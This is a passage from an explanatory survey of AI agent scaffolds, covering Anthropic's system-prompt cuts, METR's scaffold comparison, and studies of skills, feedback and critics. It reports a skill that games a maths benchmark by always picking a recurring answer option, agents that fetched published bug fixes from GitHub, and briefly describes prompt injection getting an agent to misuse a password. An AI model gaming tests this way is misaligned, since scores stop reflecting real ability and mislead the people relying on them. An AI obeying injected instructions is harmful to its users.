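Instructions can go out of date in the same way. Anthropic made only slight changes when it adapted Claude Code to Sonnet 4.5. The system prompt went from 188 lines to 169, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), and some of the removed lines were quick fixes that the new model apparently no longer needed.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), by Thariq Shihipar, reports that the company then made a much deeper cut, removing over 80% of the system prompt for models like Opus 5 and Fable 5 with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

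The rule on code comments shows the reasoning. The old prompt told Claude to write none by default and never more than one short line. This was sometimes bad advice, since complicated code can need a long explanation and some users want thorough documentation. Anthropic accepted this because older models often wrote comments that were wrong. The new prompt asks Claude to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. Strict rules had also begun to conflict. A single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", from different parts of the scaffold, and the model had to work out which to follow. Shihipar says in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that examples also constrain the new models, which are "more imaginative than the examples we give".

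The 80% figure overstates how much guidance disappeared, though, because a good part of the old prompt moved elsewhere in the scaffold. Anthropic put its advice on code review and verification into skills. It put instructions for using tools into the tool descriptions, some of which Claude now looks up only when it needs them.

Shihipar gives no scores to support the claim of "no measurable loss" from the July cut. In April, Anthropic had added an instruction to the same system prompt to make Claude less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, it hurt the quality of Claude's code, and the company withdrew it four days later. When users began to complain that spring about Claude Code, which also had other faults at the time, Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. A small loss from the July cut could therefore have escaped notice. The episode also suggests that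 prompts still mattered, since the models that the April instruction helped to make worse included Opus 4.7, then among the company's newest.

### METR's test of commercial scaffolds

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's experience with its own models and products. METR, an outside evaluator, usually tests models in two scaffolds of its own. Critics suspected that it was underestimating models as a result, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR compared its scaffolds with those two products.

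One of METR's scaffolds is a plain ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before each action, several actors propose actions, several raters compare the proposals, and the scaffold executes the highest-rated one. Claude Code and Codex have much longer prompts, which include instructions to keep to-do lists. Each developer tuned its scaffold for its own models. Claude Code can also start subagents to search through code or plan.

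METR explains its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent may need much less time than the human expert.

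METR (2026) had published horizons for both models in January, presumably from the runs that served as the baseline. METR reports the comparison as the share of bootstrap samples in which the commercial scaffold comes out ahead. Each sample is a random redraw of the results, with some tasks and runs counted more than once and others left out, and METR recalculates the horizons for each one.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Horizon in January, with confidence interval | Commercial scaffold | Samples in which the commercial scaffold was ahead |
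|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | 320 minutes (170 to 729) | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | 214 minutes (117 to 480) | Codex | 14.5% |

For Opus 4.5, each scaffold was about equally likely to come out ahead. GPT-5 did somewhat better with METR's own scaffold, but the difference was not statistically significant. Changing the model made a far more visible difference. Claude Opus 4 had a time horizon of 101 minutes, less than a third of Opus 4.5's.

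The measure is imprecise. METR (2026) notes that the intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, and that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. In March it also corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. METR concludes only that the commercial scaffolds don't make "a huge difference" for these two models, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected with this much noise.

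Some of the failures suggest that the commercial scaffolds were poorly suited to METR's tests, in which agents run unattended. The scaffolds are designed mostly for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to do more. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A shortage of tokens was probably not the cause, since quadrupling Opus 4.5's token limit to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. METR thinks that extra prompting against giving up early might help moderately, and that GPT-5-Codex, a variant of the model made for Codex, might do better in that scaffold than GPT-5 did.

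GPT-5.6 Sol's large gain from Codex on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't necessarily contradict this result, because the starting point there was a scaffold that discarded the model's reasoning. METR's scaffolds are simple, but they are not handicapped in the same way. METR tries out a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. Perhaps better scaffolds help a lot until nothing obvious obstructs the model, and only a little after that, at least on self-contained coding tasks like METR's. The choice between competent scaffolds can still matter, since METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

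### What newer models still needed

Anthropic's own experience does not support simply deleting the scaffold and waiting for better models. Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the scaffold by cutting it radically, but the smaller version could not match the original, and it was unclear which of the missing parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then began removing one part at a time, and removed the sprints that way.

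The planner stayed because, without it, even Opus 4.6 began building straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator stayed too, but it checked the whole build at the end instead of checking every sprint. With Opus 4.5, the applications had been at the limit of what the generator could build alone, and the evaluator caught serious faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do much of the same work reliably, so paying for the evaluator there was a waste. It was still worth paying for on the harder parts. In the music program, it found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

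The whole run cost $124.70. Planning cost only $0.46 and three rounds of evaluation cost $10.39. The generator then worked two more rounds to fix faults the evaluator had found, which cost another $42.77, so checking and repair together made up about 43% of the bill. Rajasekaran did not try the same request with a single agent for comparison, so the evidence for the evaluator here is the faults it found.

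The main reply to the view that scaffolds fade away is that people give better models harder work, and a scaffold can help again at the new limit. A music production program, for example, is a more ambitious request than an editor for simple games. Anthropic predicts at the end of its account that the space of interesting scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves. If so, each part of a scaffold may be temporary while the need for some scaffold persists. Sutton's examples from chess and Go don't settle this, because the task in both games stayed the same while computers got faster.

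Better models can create the need for a new scaffold. Anthropic originally ran each agent inside a single container, a sealed-off environment on a server, because earlier models could not keep track of several environments at once. Anthropic says that once models could, the single container limited them, so engineers rebuilt the system to let one agent work in many. They now try to keep only a few interfaces fixed, such as the log of events and the command that runs code, and expect to replace the components behind them. They also report that task-specific scaffolds still excel in narrow domains.

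In other cases the scaffold leaves a decision to the model. Agents usually receive the full output of every tool, needed or not. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter that output first, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. The model was the same, so the 16-point gain came from changing the scaffold, even though the change left more decisions to the model.

Some assumptions about what a model can't do are dangerous if they are wrong. For example, a builder might give an agent a password with narrow permissions, assuming the agent can do little harm with it. But an attacker who slips instructions into something the agent reads may get it to use that password, and a more capable model can do more with it. Anthropic addressed this by keeping passwords and access keys where code written by Claude can't reach them. This part of the scaffold becomes more necessary as the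 model improves.

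## The case that it depends on what makes the agent fail

Keeping a model's private reasoning and adding compaction nearly tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3, while METR found no clear difference between its own simple scaffolds and two elaborate commercial ones. On the third view, these results are compatible because a change helps when it removes whatever makes a particular agent fail. The same change can do nothing for another agent or make it worse.

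Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested this idea in November 2026 with nearly 0.9 million agent runs.

### One change at a time

Two agents usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference in their scores. To separate the causes, Jin and colleagues ran each of 1,872 tasks from nine benchmarks with every combination of four models, four skill conditions and four levels of scaffold, three times per combination. For the two middle scaffold levels, they also tried three budgets, which capped tokens, turns and time. Because every combination was run on the same tasks, they could change one element and compare the results task by task.

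The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each agent worked either without a skill or with one of three. Qwen3.5-9B wrote the first, Direct, in a single call after reading some training tasks. The other two came from methods that build a skill from an agent's own attempts. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has a model propose small edits to a skill and keeps only those that raise the score on held-back tasks. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model analyse many attempts in parallel and merge the lessons into one document. In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-9B did all of this work, and the other three models received its skills unchanged.

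Each level of scaffold adds one thing to the level before it:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Minimal | The benchmark's own prompt, plus the skill if there is one |
| Interface | A standard format for answers or tool calls, with guidance on which actions are allowed |
| Feedback | Error messages and results from failed steps, with up to three retries |
| Revision | One chance to revise the finished work |

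In the date library, the interface level would include instructions for submitting an edit. At the feedback level, the agent would see the error if the edit failed and could try again. At the revision level, it would review the finished repair once, without being told whether the repair was right. No level gives the agent the correct answer or its score.

### Absorbed, rescued and preserved gains

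Each skill's effect on Qwen3.5-9B depended on the scaffold in three ways. The table gives the points each skill added or subtracted, compared with no skill at the same level.

| Benchmark and skill | Minimal | Interface | Feedback | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, 18-word skill | +66.2 | +18.4 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA with search, Direct | −22.8 | −22.0 | +1.7 | +2.9 |
| UCSB SOP, SkillOpt | +13.5 | +15.2 | +13.3 | +3.6 |

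In the SQuAD row, the scaffold leaves the skill little to add. SQuAD supplies a passage and a question and gives credit only for an exact match. One question is about which company won a contest to have its advertisement shown free during the Super Bowl. Without a skill, the model replied in a full sentence and got no credit. With the skill's instructions to give the shortest piece of the passage that answers the question, it replied "Death Wish Coffee". The interface level also calls for a short answer, so the model gave the same reply there without the skill. By the feedback level, the score without the skill had risen from 10.7% to 78.6%.

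HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and in this version the agent has to find the articles itself. The Direct skill led Qwen3.5-9B to repeat malformed actions until it ran out of turns. At the interface level, the model scored 3.9% with the skill and 25.9% without it. At the feedback level, the scaffold corrected the problem the skill had caused by returning each malformed action as an error, and the score with the skill rose to 28.4%. Of the 221 runs that went from failure to success, 215 did so after one of these error messages.

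UCSB SOP tests whether an agent follows a business procedure. Without a skill, the agent made a payment even though one of the conditions for it had failed. The payment system raised no error, so the scaffold had nothing to feed back. The SkillOpt skill added the missing check, and its gain persisted through the feedback level but shrank at the revision level.

These are selected examples, and most combinations showed smaller effects. Jin and colleagues compared the minimal and feedback levels for all 96 combinations of skill, model and benchmark. Using a threshold of five points, they counted 18 absorbed gains, 12 preserved gains and four rescues. In 45 combinations the skill made no material difference at either level, and in 11 it did harm that the scaffold did not undo. The large rescues occurred only with Qwen3.5-9B, because no skill badly harmed the stronger models in a way that feedback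 could undo.

The effects are also closer to additive than the examples suggest. A formula that sums one effect each for the model, the skill and the scaffold predicts an average of 73% of the variation in held-out scores across eight benchmarks. Letting the effects depend on one another raises this to 81%. So the interactions are real, but the formula predicts most of the variation without them.

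### How much of the gain was answer format

Averaged over all models and skills, the best level of scaffold raised scores on SQuAD by 44.3 points. When Jin and colleagues rescored the same runs, giving credit to any reasonably short response that contained a correct answer, the gain fell to 2.1 points. Even at the minimal scaffold level, 93% of responses had contained the answer, usually inside a longer phrase. In the version of HotpotQA that supplies the passages, rescoring reduced the best gain from 48.2 points to zero.

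The gain on Amazon SOP, an aircraft-inspection task with many tool calls, fell only slightly, from 48.0 points to 46.3. Agents on this task had often submitted a report before collecting the readings it required, and feedback made them go back for the readings. Judging by a closer check of the failed runs, about half of the gain came from clear repairs of this kind. Up to 40% of the gain might still come from fitting the answer into the required fields.

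All 44 points on SQuAD are useful to a company whose software reads only the answer field, and the gain required no retraining. It fits the claim that poor scaffolds hide ability that models already have. In this case, though, anyone who read the responses could already see that ability, and the scaffold did not help the model understand the passage any better.

### A skill that made a stronger model look ignorant

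Format also explains why a skill produced by one model sharply lowered another model's accuracy. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the unchanged SkillOpt skill that Qwen3.5-9B had produced for HotpotQA with supplied passages. At the interface level, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 62.0% of the questions correctly without the skill and 13.6% with it.

The model could still answer correctly, and a correct answer appeared in 74.1% of its responses with the skill and 76.8% without. But the skill made the model fill its answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts and verification notes, which the scorer compared with a short correct answer and rejected. More scaffolding did not help, and the score was 12.2% at both higher levels. The feedback level prompts the model again only when the answer field is missing or invalid, and a worksheet in that field counted as valid. The revision level let the model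 review its work, but the model was never told that the worksheet was the problem.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the skill was fitted too closely to the model it was built on, but their scores only partly support this. The skill also lowered that model's own interface-level score (Qwen3.5-9B, from 59.3% to 44.0%), and some of the loss remained when they scored the content of the answers. It changed the scores of the two Claude models by two points or less. So the skill was poor even for its own model, and one of the three others happened to follow it in a disastrous way.

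The result is also weak evidence about how well SkillOpt works when used as its designers intended. In the grid, Qwen3.5-9B both attempted the tasks and edited the skill, whereas Yang, Gong and colleagues use a separate frontier model to edit it. They report an average gain of 23.5 points for GPT-5.5 across six benchmarks. Other transfers have gone well, including some that Ni and colleagues report from a smaller model to a larger one.

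To see whether the problem was a weak model writing the skills, Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rebuild the skills for UCSB SOP and tested them on Qwen3.5-9B. The new Trace2Skill version scored 67.4%, ahead of a short human-written skill at 62.0%. But the new SkillOpt version scored 59.3%, below the 65.3% for the version Qwen3.5-9B had written, so using a better model to write the skills evidently isn't enough.

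The human-written skills were generally hard to beat. Trace2Skill started from a few human-written lines on each of seven benchmarks. On five of them, the evolved version did no better in validation, so the study kept the original lines, including the 18-word SQuAD skill. At least one rejection was a mistake. HotpotQA validation used only 20 tasks, and the rejected version later beat the human-written one by 11.6 points in the search setting.

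An evolved skill can also exploit a quirk of the benchmark. In a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, one answer option recurs and is correct whenever it appears, and the Trace2Skill document included a rule for choosing it. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions with that option, but fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. Average accuracy rose, but little of the gain came from better mathematics.

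### Missing knowledge

Reminding an agent to check its work can't give it a fact it lacks. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with no evidence supplied, the strongest and weakest models were 60.9 points apart. The best skill added 0.1 points on average, and no level of scaffold added anything.

Jin and colleagues then tried different ways of giving Qwen3.5-9B what it lacked, on 300 questions:

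| What the agent received | Correct answers | Wrong answers (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 5.0% | 263 |
| A skill listing 90 other questions and their answers | 6.3% | 251 |
| A skill telling it to answer only from memory it trusts, and otherwise to request a search | 2.0% | 45 |
| The same skill, with search results when requested | 60.0% | 54 |
| Relevant passages with every question, and no skill | 72.0% | 34 |

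Telling the agent to admit ignorance removed most of the wrong guesses, which is valuable in itself, but accuracy rose only when the agent received the information it lacked. The search covered only the source pages for these questions, so an agent searching the open web would probably do worse.

Jin and colleagues treat missing knowledge as something to fix with a stronger model or outside information. But a search tool is part of a scaffold, and here it helped about as much as replacing the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 67.8% at the same level without search. The experiment therefore shows that a scaffold can help when knowledge is missing, but it has to bring that knowledge in, because rearranging what the model already has won't produce it.

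### Matching the change to the failure

If the cause of a failure determines the remedy, knowing the cause should let us predict what will help. Jin and colleagues sorted failures by their earliest decisive error. Before looking at the outcomes, they predicted that skills would help with broken procedures, the feedback level with execution and format errors, and a stronger model with missing knowledge. They then compared the effect of each change on 748 of Qwen3.5-9B's failures. The table gives the average score after each change, in per cent.

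| Cause of failure | Plain rerun | Trace2Skill | Feedback level | High budget | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure not followed (53 failures) | 9.4 | 20.8 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 37.7 |
| Execution or answer format (428) | 4.3 | 18.4 | 33.5 | 5.2 | 48.2 |
| Missing knowledge (267) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 65.5 |

Among the changes that kept the same model, the predicted change did best for both procedure and execution failures. This is good evidence that the cause of a failure matters, at least for execution failures, which come from six benchmarks. The evidence on procedures is thin, because all 53 failures come from UCSB SOP and the skill's advantage over the average of the other changes could be chance. The failures from missing knowledge all come from SimpleQA.

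The last column supports the view that progress will come from better models. GPT-5.6 Sol rescued the most failures of every kind, including those that feedback was supposed to fix. A builder who can switch to a stronger model may not need to diagnose why the agent failed, so the diagnosis is more useful to someone who has to keep a small model for reasons of cost or privacy.

The labels are also incomplete. Jin and colleagues could assign a cause to only 56.5% of the failures they collected, and the rest responded less often to a change of scaffold or model. When one of the researchers checked a sample of labels based on logs and error records, the exact cause was often debatable. But in 51 of the 63 cases where the researcher could settle on a cause, it pointed to the same kind of remedy as the original label.

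For each failure, the study compared four single changes: an alternative skill, the feedback level, the high budget and an alternative model. In 59.7% of these comparisons, none of the four produced a success. Some of these failures might still be fixable, because each comparison included only one of the three alternative skills and one of the three alternative models, and that model could be weaker than the original. The comparisons also didn't test changes together, although a search tool with a suitable skill, for example, had fixed many of the SimpleQA failures.

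### Why feedback is not recovery

An error message leads to a correct result only if it reaches the model, the model acts on it, the repair works, and the rest of the task is also done correctly. Agents failed at different steps in this sequence.

On a set of hard programming tasks, Qwen3.5-9B was shown an error in 70% to 76% of its runs at the feedback level but repaired at most 2% of those errors, because the test results were too coarse to point to a fix. The date library's message (expected 30, got 29) gives a programmer much more information than a bare "test failed". On spreadsheets, the model repaired about two-thirds of the errors it was shown, but only about a fifth of those runs succeeded, because fixing one formula rarely makes the whole workbook correct.

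Silent errors are even harder to fix. Jin and colleagues divided Qwen3.5-9B's failures at the interface level by whether they left a visible signal, such as a tool error or a missing answer. On SQuAD, the feedback level rescued 76.9% of the failures with a signal and 1.3% of those without one. Nearly all of these rescues corrected the format. On HotpotQA with search, the rates were 24.2% and 1.5%. On spreadsheets they were much closer, at 21.5% and 17.4%. The feedback level also allows up to three retries, so some rescues may be due more to the extra attempts than to the message.

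### When correction spoils good work

A scaffold could try to catch silent errors by adding a critic, a second model that monitors the agent and intervenes when it predicts failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic that predicted failure well. Given one step from a run that would fail and one from a run that would succeed, it rated the first as more likely to fail about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the scaffold either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

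The accurate critic mostly made agents worse. On HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 scored 64.0% on its own and at most 38.5% with correction. With correction, GLM-4.7 scored at most 70.3%, and Qwen-3-8B dropped from 57.0% to at most 54.7%.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the agent's success rate without correction, *r* the share of its failures that correction rescues, and *d* the share of its successes that correction spoils. Then

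$$\text{net change} = (1 - p)\,r - p\,d$$

In one round of 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly by itself. Correction fixed 7 of the 42 wrong answers (*r* = 0.167) and spoiled 11 of the 58 correct ones (*d* = 0.190). The net change is 0.42 × 0.167 − 0.58 × 0.190 = 0.07 − 0.11 = −0.04, a loss of four points.

Correction helps only when (1 − *p*)*r* is larger than *pd*, which rearranges to

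$$p < \frac{r}{r + d}$$

For Qwen-3-8B the limit is 0.167 / 0.357, or 47%, and its success rate was higher, at 58%. Vasudev and colleagues write the condition equivalently in terms of the failure rate, 1 − *p*, which has to exceed *d*/(*r* + *d*), which is 53% here. The agent failed only 42% of the time.

The same formula predicts a gain for an agent that usually fails. In a pilot of 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 10.7% of the time, with *r* at about 0.12 and *d* at about 0.56. Correction spoiled more than half of the successes, but there were few of them, so the formula still gives a gain of 4.7 points (0.107 − 0.060), which matches the pilot's measured result. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best gain was 2.8 points. The pilot's value for *d* is very rough because it rests on about five successes per round.

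Vasudev and colleagues also give rates for each model, pooled over HotpotQA and GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants:

| Model | Failures rescued (*r*) | Successes spoiled (*d*) | Success rate below which correction helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 25% | 15% | 63% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17% | 22% | 44% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12% | 35% | 26% |

The order of the models is plausible, but the rates do not fit the paper's results. They are based on counts in which correction rescued 58 of GLM-4.7's failures and spoiled only 13 of its successes. That would be a clear improvement, yet correction did not improve the model on either benchmark. For MiniMax-M2.1, the rescues and spoiled successes nearly cancel out, but its scores fell by at least 25 points. The matched round of 100 questions is a safer illustration.

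Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. In one example, Qwen-3-8B was asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, and it immediately came up with the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic then intervened, and the agent began to search. The search triggered more interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

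Better prediction would have helped less than one might expect. Qwen-3-8B scored 57% with no interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random. More detailed warnings helped Qwen-3-8B a little but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score from 36.7% to 24.7%. Agents also correct some errors unprompted. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of this self-recovery, notes that the effect of help depends on its content and on how well it fits what the agent is doing.

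A perfect critic would interrupt only the runs that were going to fail, so *d* would be zero and the gain would be (1 − *p*)*r*. Vasudev and colleagues estimate this ceiling at 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotpotQA, depending on the model. Their conclusion mentions a lower figure, 1 to 3 points, for settings that favour correction. That is close to what their real critic achieved on ALFWorld, but it is not a general ceiling, since the pilot's figures give a gain of almost 11 points for a perfect critic on ALFWorld.

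Letting the agent finish two separate attempts and keeping the better one has a higher maximum gain on HotpotQA, 6.7 to 11.0 points, because nothing disrupts a good run. But that maximum also assumes a perfect judge, and the method requires a second attempt.

Ordinary error feedback does less harm than a critic. Across 85,392 matched runs in the study by Jin and colleagues, moving from the interface level to the feedback level turned 8.5% of failures into successes and 5.9% of successes into failures. The starting success rate was 46.7%, so the net gain was 1.8 percentage points. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since even on SimpleQA, where feedback has almost nothing to act on, 365 runs changed from wrong to right and 396 from right to wrong.

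### Choosing a change in advance

If the third view is right, a program that recognises the likely cause of failure should pick the right remedy for each task. Jin and colleagues built two such programs for Qwen3.5-9B. One chose from the text of the task and scored 39.4%, and the other predicted the cause of failure first and scored 40.1%. Both scored lower than always using the Trace2Skill skill with the feedback level, which scored 45.3%. Waiting for signs of trouble before calling a stronger model added only about a point, because 89% of the failures that remained at the feedback level showed no such signs.

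Choosing once per benchmark worked much better. Jin and colleagues tried Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 tasks with known answers, then used the model that did better on those tasks for the whole benchmark. This averaged 57.4% and cost 36% less than giving every task to GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 53.5%. The saving is somewhat overstated, because the calculation treats Qwen3.5-9B as free to run and leaves out the work of preparing the 20 answers.

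Token use is another reason to test before adding parts. The Direct and SkillOpt skills typically doubled token use, and in about two-thirds of comparisons they changed the score by less than five points. The revision level also doubled token use, and it improved the score by five points or more in only seven of 96 comparisons. The feedback level typically used almost no extra tokens and never lowered the score by five points or more.

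Vasudev and colleagues likewise recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching on a critic, to estimate *p*, *r* and *d* for the agent. They warn that estimates from one kind of work, such as answering questions, are probably unreliable for another, such as writing code.

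## How much the scaffold matters when the model and tasks are held fixed

The three views differ on how large a scaffold's effect is and whether it shrinks as models improve. To measure the effect, researchers run the same model on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds and compare the scores. They also need to know how much scores vary between repeated runs of the same agent, which most published comparisons don't report.

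### The difference a rerun makes

A language model picks its words partly at random, so an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings, and had each agent try each one three times at the same setting. On average, an agent solved 61.2% of tasks at least once but only 28.2% all three times, so its results varied between attempts on about a third of the tasks.

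Total scores are steadier than results on individual tasks, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which ten runs of an unchanged agent still differed by up to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs. Scores vary more with fewer tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports on an agent that scored 73.3% on 15 tasks and 86.7% when run again, a difference of two tasks. The largest difference between scaffolds in that experiment was 26.7 points, or four tasks.

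Suppose two scaffolds attempt the same 45 tasks. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't help to tell them apart, so a statistical test uses only the tasks on which they disagree. When Liu and Han reran unchanged agents on 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the outcome typically changed on 13% of them, or about six. If two scaffolds are equally good, each of six disagreements is as likely to favour one as the other, and the probability that all six favour the same one is

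$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03$$

If all six disagreements go the same way, the probability of such a lopsided result by chance is just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If they split five to one, the probability of a result at least that lopsided is 22%. The result is therefore significant only if all six go the same way, which is a difference of 13 points. Liu and Han calculate that a study of 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. A study of 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

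### Gaps of up to 28 points on GAIA

Starace's 28-point gap comes from the most careful of the experiments that found large effects. Starace registered predictions in advance, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The scaffolds were a plain ReAct loop, the planner-actor-rater design, and the design in which a fresh prompt carries out a plan written beforehand. The table shows the difference in points between each model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds.

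| Model | Easier questions, technical errors excluded | Harder questions, technical errors excluded | Harder questions, errors counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. With errors excluded, the three Claude models fit that prediction on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap of all between its best and worst scaffolds. Because this gap can't be negative, chance alone would produce one of a few points, and GPT-5.5's gaps are not much larger than that.

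The two columns for the harder questions differ because Anthropic's software mishandled a response from one web tool. This cut many attempts short, mostly in the two more elaborate scaffolds. With Opus, 18% of the planner-actor-rater attempts on harder questions did not finish. The gap is 28 points if the unfinished attempts would have succeeded as often as the others, and 14 points if they would all have failed. The true gap is presumably in between, which is still large.

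It is less clear that the design of the loop produced the gap. The ReAct baseline had an interactive browser and no text editor, whereas the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. In Starace's regression, those two gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct, although only one has a rater to review the work. Much of the gap could therefore come from the tools. The two scaffolds with identical tools make a cleaner comparison, and the most striking difference between them is that Haiku answered only 22.6% of the easier questions correctly when it had to plan first, clearly fewer than with the planner-actor-rater design.

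Starace also switched off the models' private reasoning, contrary to the registered plan, to keep costs predictable. A model that can't reason before it acts may benefit more from a separate planning step, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use.

### What leaderboards add

Leaderboards cover many more combinations of model and scaffold than one researcher can afford to run. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the best and worst scaffolds for the same model are typically 15.6 points apart on the SWE-bench leaderboard. When a team submitted the same scaffold and model again later, the scores typically differed by 5.4 points. But teams choose what to submit, and a scaffold can change a good deal while keeping the same name. Three entries that listed the same scaffold and model solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 bugs.

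Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models and typically runs each one in a scaffold built for the benchmark and in a general one. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold saving is worth roughly two years of progress.

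They also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. They first account for the benchmark and the price of each run, then compare how much knowing the scaffold or the model improves the prediction. Better models often cost more, so controlling for price has probably removed part of the models' contribution. The finding is therefore about performance at a given price, and it doesn't mean that a weak model in a good scaffold beats a strong one in a bad scaffold.

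Gundlach and colleagues stress that the size of the effect also depends on the baseline. In their general scaffold, the model takes every action by writing Python code, even to search the web. They note that many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better still if the baseline had allowed no tool calls. Some of the specialised scaffolds may also be overfitted to their benchmarks.

### Finished coding products

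The range is much narrower among popular coding agents. Liu and Han compared Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold that gives the model only a shell. They ran seven models in all three and repeated many of the runs. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 bugs. Where the table has two figures, the second is from a rerun.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 bugs) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
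|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 78.2% | 69.7% |
| OpenCode | 93.4% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 70.1% | 66.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 79.3% | 71.5%, 70.3% |

Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call to the model and mini-SWE-agent sends 800, but their average scores differed by only 0.2 points. The 90% confidence intervals exclude a difference of more than 2 points on average or 5 points on any of the four models. METR's comparison of commercial scaffolds with its own also suggested little difference, but was too noisy to bound it as tightly.

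Changing the scaffold altered the outcome on 13% of the 45 hard tasks, the same share as a rerun, while changing the model altered it on 26%. A model also edited nearly the same files after a change of scaffold as after a rerun. Liu and Han also tested Claude Opus 5 with altered versions of Claude Code. Removing the editing tools, removing the shell, and going back to a release from a year earlier each left the score within one task of the original.

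The DeepSeek column shows why the reruns matter. In the first run, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. A researcher who had done only the second run could have published that difference as an effect of the scaffold. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

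Two larger differences involve OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds, probably because, unlike Claude Code, it does not ask the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts. This fits that explanation but could be chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, pooled over two runs, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

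Liu and Han cut the agents off from the internet for all these runs. In early trials with web access, the agents fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts. If one scaffold could browse and another could not, a reader could easily mistake fetching the fix for better programming.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

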